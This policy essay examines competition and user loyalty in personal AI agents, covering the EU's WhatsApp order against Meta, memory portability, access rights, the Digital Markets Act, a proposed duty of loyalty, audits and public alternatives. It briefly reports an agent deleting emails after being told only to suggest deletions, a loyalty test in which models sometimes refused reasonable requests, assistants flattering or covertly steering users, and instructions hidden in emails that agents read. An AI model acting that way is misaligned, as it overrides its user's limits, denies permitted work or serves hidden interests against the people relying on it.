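Meta's main objections are that WhatsApp isn't an important way for assistants to reach people, and that "some of the largest companies in the world" now get a paid product for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's claim that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

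The court may disagree with the Commission. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, in 2001 the court suspended a similar order against the company IMS Health within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

Meta's second objection matters to anyone worried about a single dominant assistant. The three companies that complained to the Commission were small, but the order, while exposing Meta to more competition, also gave OpenAI, which has the world's most widely used assistant, a free way to reach WhatsApp's users. The Commission could have tried to write terms that favoured small developers, but by restoring the old terms it could argue that it was asking Meta to do nothing new.

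The case may also backfire by encouraging companies that have watched Meta's difficulties to keep their next products closed from the start. Steptoe explains that it is easier to prove an abuse when a dominant company withdraws access than when it never gave any, because the Commission then generally has to show that rivals can't do without the access. FitzGerald observes that a platform can shut out its rivals without attracting an investigation if it never opens up.

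Some assistants run on models rented from a competitor. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes requiring developers who rent out models to treat all the applications built on them neutrally, much as net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat websites. OpenAI, for example, couldn't give ChatGPT's competitors a slower version of its model. Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to block competing assistants, but assistants built on its model would still contain any slant the developer had trained into it.

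### What has to move with the user

A user with access to ten assistants may still feel unable to leave the one that has built up information about them. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence recommended that people be able to switch agents without losing much information or functionality. This standard is hard to meet because an agent holds several kinds of things that its user would miss.

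The table compares them with what Anthropic's import tool can transfer. The tool relies on copying and pasting, so it can transfer only text that the old assistant can and will produce.

| What the old agent holds | Example | Does copying and pasting transfer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the user has stated | A nut allergy | Yes, if the old assistant lists them all |
| Things it has inferred | The user puts off replying to their landlord | Only if the old assistant reveals them |
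| Past conversations and files | Two years of notes for a novel | No, except as a summary |
| Connections to other services | Email, calendar and bank | No, the user has to log in to each again |
| Standing tasks and permissions | Pay any bill under €50 without asking | As a description, which the user has to set up again |

FitzGerald argues that users should at least have a right to export their memories, conversations and uploaded files in a standard, human-readable format. ChatGPT already lets people download their conversations. European data protection law gives people a right to move personal data they have provided from one company to another, but regulators don't apply this right to what a company has inferred about them. These inferences may be the hardest part to rebuild, since the user may not know what they are.

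Even a complete export doesn't include later changes. Someone who wants to try two agents side by side needs both to be updated when, say, a dinner moves from Thursday to Friday. The agents would have to either share updates continuously or both read from a memory that belongs to the user. OpenClaw, the open-source agent, takes the second approach.

Portability creates privacy risks. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that an agent with access to many parts of someone's life can infer things they never told it, such as money troubles or their immigration status. An export that included these inferences could reveal more about a person than any other file. A thief or a violent partner who got into the account could take all of it in one download. The export would also contain messages from friends who never agreed to the transfer.

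The old developer could send the data directly to the new provider after checking the user's identity, so that the user never had to store it. But somebody would have to decide which providers were safe enough to receive the data. If the old developer decided, it could use security as an excuse to refuse a rival.

### Access to other services

An agent with all of a user's memories is still of little use if the user's shops and banks refuse to deal with it. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) proposes a legal right of access that would stop platforms from turning people away because of the software they use to reach them. Boulos gives the example of Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop other companies' AI tools, such as the search tool Glean, from using data in its messaging service, Slack. Ordinary competition law may not help, because many companies block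 outside agents and most of them aren't monopolies. Boulos works for Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

The ACCESS Act, a bill before the US Congress with sponsors from both parties, would create a narrower right. Large platforms would have to let outside agents inspect, and possibly remove, the personal data that the platforms hold about a user. Its sponsors first drafted the bill after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The consultancy got the data from the maker of a quiz app, which had collected it through a connection that Facebook had opened to outside developers. Greater openness can therefore cause the kind of harm that prompted the bill.

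The common protocols that agents use carry similar risks. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation, the check on what an agent may do, optional. When developers leave out such protections, attackers may be able to intercept and read an agent's messages. The protocols also don't limit what a company can do with the data an agent collects. Early smartphone apps could similarly copy people's contacts, and Apple and Google restricted the apps only after scandals and action by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

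The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, now hosts the body that manages MCP, so Anthropic no longer controls the protocol alone. This partly meets the French authority's recommendation that shopping agents use open standards, developed in a transparent process that no dominant company can control.

A right of access would also help the most popular agent. The refusals by Amazon and several banks make it harder for any one agent to run a person's whole life. If the law made them admit all agents, small developers could compete, but a dominant developer would also be free of one of its main obstacles. The right is therefore safer when combined with portable memory, because users who let one agent into everything could still replace it.

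### Does the Digital Markets Act cover agents?

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. The Commission doesn't have to prove in each case that a gatekeeper is dominant or that its behaviour has harmed competition, as it would under ordinary competition law. But it can designate a company only for a service on the act's list, which includes operating systems, search engines, web browsers and virtual assistants.

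The act mostly covers cases in which a gatekeeper shuts out other companies' agents. The Commission has already designated the main phone and computer operating systems under the act, so their owners must let users remove most preinstalled apps and give competitors the same access to a device's features as they give themselves. The Commission relied on these duties when it ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants.

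Meta is a gatekeeper under the act, but Steptoe explains that none of the act's duties quite covered what it had done with WhatsApp. The rule requiring messaging apps to work together applies to competing messaging services, and an AI assistant isn't one. The Commission therefore had to use ordinary competition law.

It is less clear what would happen if an agent became powerful enough to shut out other businesses. ICLE, a think tank that is sceptical of early regulation, explains that the act doesn't cover a new AI company just because it is large. ChatGPT would have to fit one of the services the act lists. The best match is probably "virtual assistant", defined as software that processes demands, tasks or questions. Lawmakers had voice assistants such as Alexa in mind, but the definition could also cover a personal agent. If the Commission designated ChatGPT in this category, OpenAI couldn't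 rank its own services above similar ones from competitors, and it would have to let users take their data elsewhere.

Gatekeepers under the act normally need a large number of business users, but the act may not count every business that gets customers through an assistant. It counts developers who make their software accessible through the assistant. If an agent visits a bakery's website to order bread, the bakery may not count, even if half its orders arrive this way, because it has done nothing to make itself accessible through the assistant.

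ICLE doubts that designation would solve the problem. Many of the act's rules target companies that favour their own products, such as a search engine that promotes its own shopping site, but an assistant could decide which shops people see without owning a shop.

The Commission concluded in its first review of the act, in 2026, that the law didn't need to change. ICLE thinks the Commission has chosen caution without solving its dilemma. If it acts too soon, it may discourage experiments in a market whose shape nobody can predict, but if it waits too long, a new gatekeeper may already be in place. Early laws can also fail quickly. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect.

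Some rules could do more harm than others if governments adopt them too early. If a government requires developers to let users export their memories, and the market then stays competitive, developers will have spent some money on a feature that people may like anyway. A detailed rule about how agents must rank shops could do more harm, because it might prevent developers from improving the design.

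France's competition authority also prefers to start with the law that already exists. It recommends non-binding guidance before new legislation, and wants any new rules to be European instead of national. It asks regulators to watch three things in particular:

- large companies' investments in, and partnerships with, competing developers of agents
- whether people can in practice choose an agent other than the one built into their device
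- the criteria by which agents select, rank and recommend services.

The authority also asks the Commission to consider whether the DMA should cover the online marketplaces where companies such as Amazon offer other developers' models. It wants the public, especially young people, to understand agents better, and the state's experts to do more technical studies of them. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* notes that the opinion is advisory and accuses no company of breaking the law.

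### A duty of loyalty

People who have an alternative still need to know when to use it, but an agent can work against them without their noticing. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's.

One remedy is to make companies disclose these interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is useful but not enough. Users need time and skill to judge a disclosure, and an alternative to switch to if they dislike what they learn. They also can't see the options that an agent rejected. In the sponsored-book experiment, labels and a warning didn't clearly reduce the assistant's influence, even though users could see all the books.

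The Stanford brief therefore proposes a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and offer an agent, since software can't be sued and has no money to pay damages. It would include at least four obligations:

1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
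3. Use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

A developer could break the third obligation without harming any user. A lawyer who uses a client's secrets to trade shares breaks the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't use what it learns from its agent's purchases to compete with the shops, even if every user got a good deal.

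The Open Markets Institute report *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by senior fellow Sally Hubbard, makes broader proposals. Hubbard would also apply the duties of human agents, such as estate agents and lawyers, to AI agents that do similar work. She would give individuals strong protection from surveillance, modelled on the data protections companies already get when they buy AI agents. She also wants meaningful transparency and audits, systems that work together, and measures to stop the largest technology companies from using their infrastructure to shut out competitors. The two proposals complement each other. The Stanford brief sets out in more detail what a loyal company would have to do, and Hubbard pays more attention to whether users would have other companies to choose from.

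A duty of loyalty would probably need new legislation. *AI Agents are not ready* explains that, in law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, who keeps a right to control what the agent does. Users don't have this control over a model, because its developer and others can also shape what it does. Genasci Smith and colleagues agree that American courts are unlikely to impose the duty on their own. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would forbid AI agents from benefiting themselves at the user's expense.

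Some evidence suggests that current models could follow such a duty. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* describes a test with 47 scenarios. When a model's instructions spelled out its duties, it nearly always asked for confirmation where required and turned down kickbacks. But it sometimes wrongly treated reasonable requests as unauthorized and refused them. The test is small, and it measures what a model does when its developer wants it to be loyal, while the law would have to deal with developers who don't.

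The Stanford proposal is also deliberately narrow. It covers an agent only when it acts for a user within the task the user has given it, starting with fields such as health and finance. It would apply to an agent that books an expensive partner hotel, but not to an assistant that gives a slanted answer to a question about a candidate. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes designing conversational assistants as "digital fiduciaries" too, which would bring advice within the duty. But loyalty is harder to define in politics than in travel, where a court can compare the prices of two hotels. No court can say which candidate is in a user's best interests, and most people wouldn't want it to. For political answers, a duty not to deceive users or hide the developer's own interest seems more workable than a duty to give the best advice.

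Enforcement is another weak point. An agent that costs each of 50 million users €2 a year takes €100 million a year, but hardly any users would know, and none would sue over €2. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, rather than leaving enforcement to private lawsuits. They also want agents to carry a digital identity that lets a bank or shop see who runs them and what the user has authorised. At present an agent often logs in with its user's password, so the bank can't tell the agent from the user.

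### Audits and published rules

An outside audit is the most direct way to find steering. The 41 questions that revealed Grok's shift wouldn't be enough for personal agents, which can treat each user differently, so a test would need many realistic users. Suppose a developer slants the answers for one user in a hundred. The chance that an auditor with *n* randomly chosen users includes at least one of them is

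1 − 0.99^*n*.

With 41 users the chance is about 34 percent, and with 300 it is about 95 percent. The auditor would still have to show that the odd answers weren't an accident. If the agent behaved well towards new accounts, adding more of them wouldn't help. The auditor would have to inspect the developer's systems from inside or get real users to share their conversations, as volunteers with the Powermeter browser extension shared their searches.

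Published rules make an audit easier if they are the rules in use, which wasn't always true of Grok. An auditor with inside access could compare the published instructions with the real ones. A law could require a second person to approve each change to an assistant's instructions and the company to keep a dated record of it. This would make it harder for one employee, though not for the whole leadership, to redirect the service in secret. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

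Audits, registration and liability cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Strict rules for every developer could therefore protect the large developers they are meant to restrain. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the most expensive duties only to companies above a certain size, as the ACCESS Act does.

Government oversight could also give the state the power that it takes from the developer. Warner's draft would have the FTC keep a register of trusted agent providers. The Stanford brief suggests that Congress go further and require providers to meet technical standards for identity before they can register. Such a register would help a bank recognise a fraudulent agent, but an official who can strike a developer off the list can also ask that developer for favours. Boulos gives examples of governments acting through private companies, including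 American police forces that avoided needing a warrant by buying people's flight records from airlines. Colville similarly warns that states with influence over the firms could end up controlling the agents.

It helps if auditors don't have to decide which political answers are correct on subjects such as immigration or taxes. They could check whether an assistant answers the same question differently for voters in different districts, or treats a story about its developer differently from the same story about a competitor. But these checks would miss an assistant that gave everyone the same slanted answer. Journalists and rival developers can look for that kind of bias from outside, and it seems safer to leave that work to them than to a ministry.

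### Open and public alternatives

Some designs would leave a developer with less power to abuse. A modular agent such as OpenClaw, for example, isn't tied to any one developer's model. FitzGerald explains that its users can divide their questions among several developers, so that none of them sees everything. Users can also run a small open-weight model on their own device for the most sensitive tasks. Several Chinese companies have launched similar products since OpenClaw appeared in November 2025.

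This design makes it much easier to leave, and nobody can redirect all the users' agents with one edit. But a user who connects OpenClaw to a slanted model will still get slanted answers, and downloading the model wouldn't help if the slant came from its training. Users can protect themselves by asking another model the same question, if they think to do it.

The user also takes on much of the work of keeping the agent secure. With an ordinary assistant, one company protects the whole system, but OpenClaw users have to judge for themselves whether an add-on is safe, and attackers have written malicious ones to steal data. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Even without an attacker, the agent can fail. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it only to suggest deletions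 and wait for her approval. If this can happen to a specialist, most people will want somebody else to look after their agent. Chinese authorities have restricted the use of OpenClaw in banks and government agencies because of such risks.

A company can take over some of this work without closing the system. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, and its product NemoClaw adds security and privacy tools to OpenClaw. NemoClaw uses Nvidia's own models unless the user picks others, which is convenient but gives Nvidia the advantage of being the default. How open such a product is will depend on how many people change the setting.

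A public body could also run an assistant. Switzerland took a step in this direction in September 2025, when its public universities released Apertus, an open model that anyone can download and study. Running a popular agent for a whole country would be a much bigger project. At EY's estimate of $1.20 for a complex task, one such task a day for each of 10 million people would cost about $4.4 billion a year. Simple answers cost far less, so a public assistant that only answered questions would be more realistic.

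A public assistant could be useful even if few people chose it. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a firm's power depends on how much better its service is than the best alternative, so a decent public assistant would limit how badly a private developer could treat its users, provided they knew about it and could move their saved memories to it. A hospital could also fall back on it if a foreign government cut off its usual model.

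Ministers could control what a publicly funded assistant tells people. Public broadcasters face the same problem, and some countries protect them with independent boards and funding that lasts for several years. These protections can fail, as they did in Poland after 2015, when the governing party changed the law and put its allies in charge of public television. A country could lower the risk by paying several universities or libraries to run separate assistants on open models, each with its own published rules. A government that wanted to change the answers would then have to pressure all the operators, and users could switch away from any that gave in.
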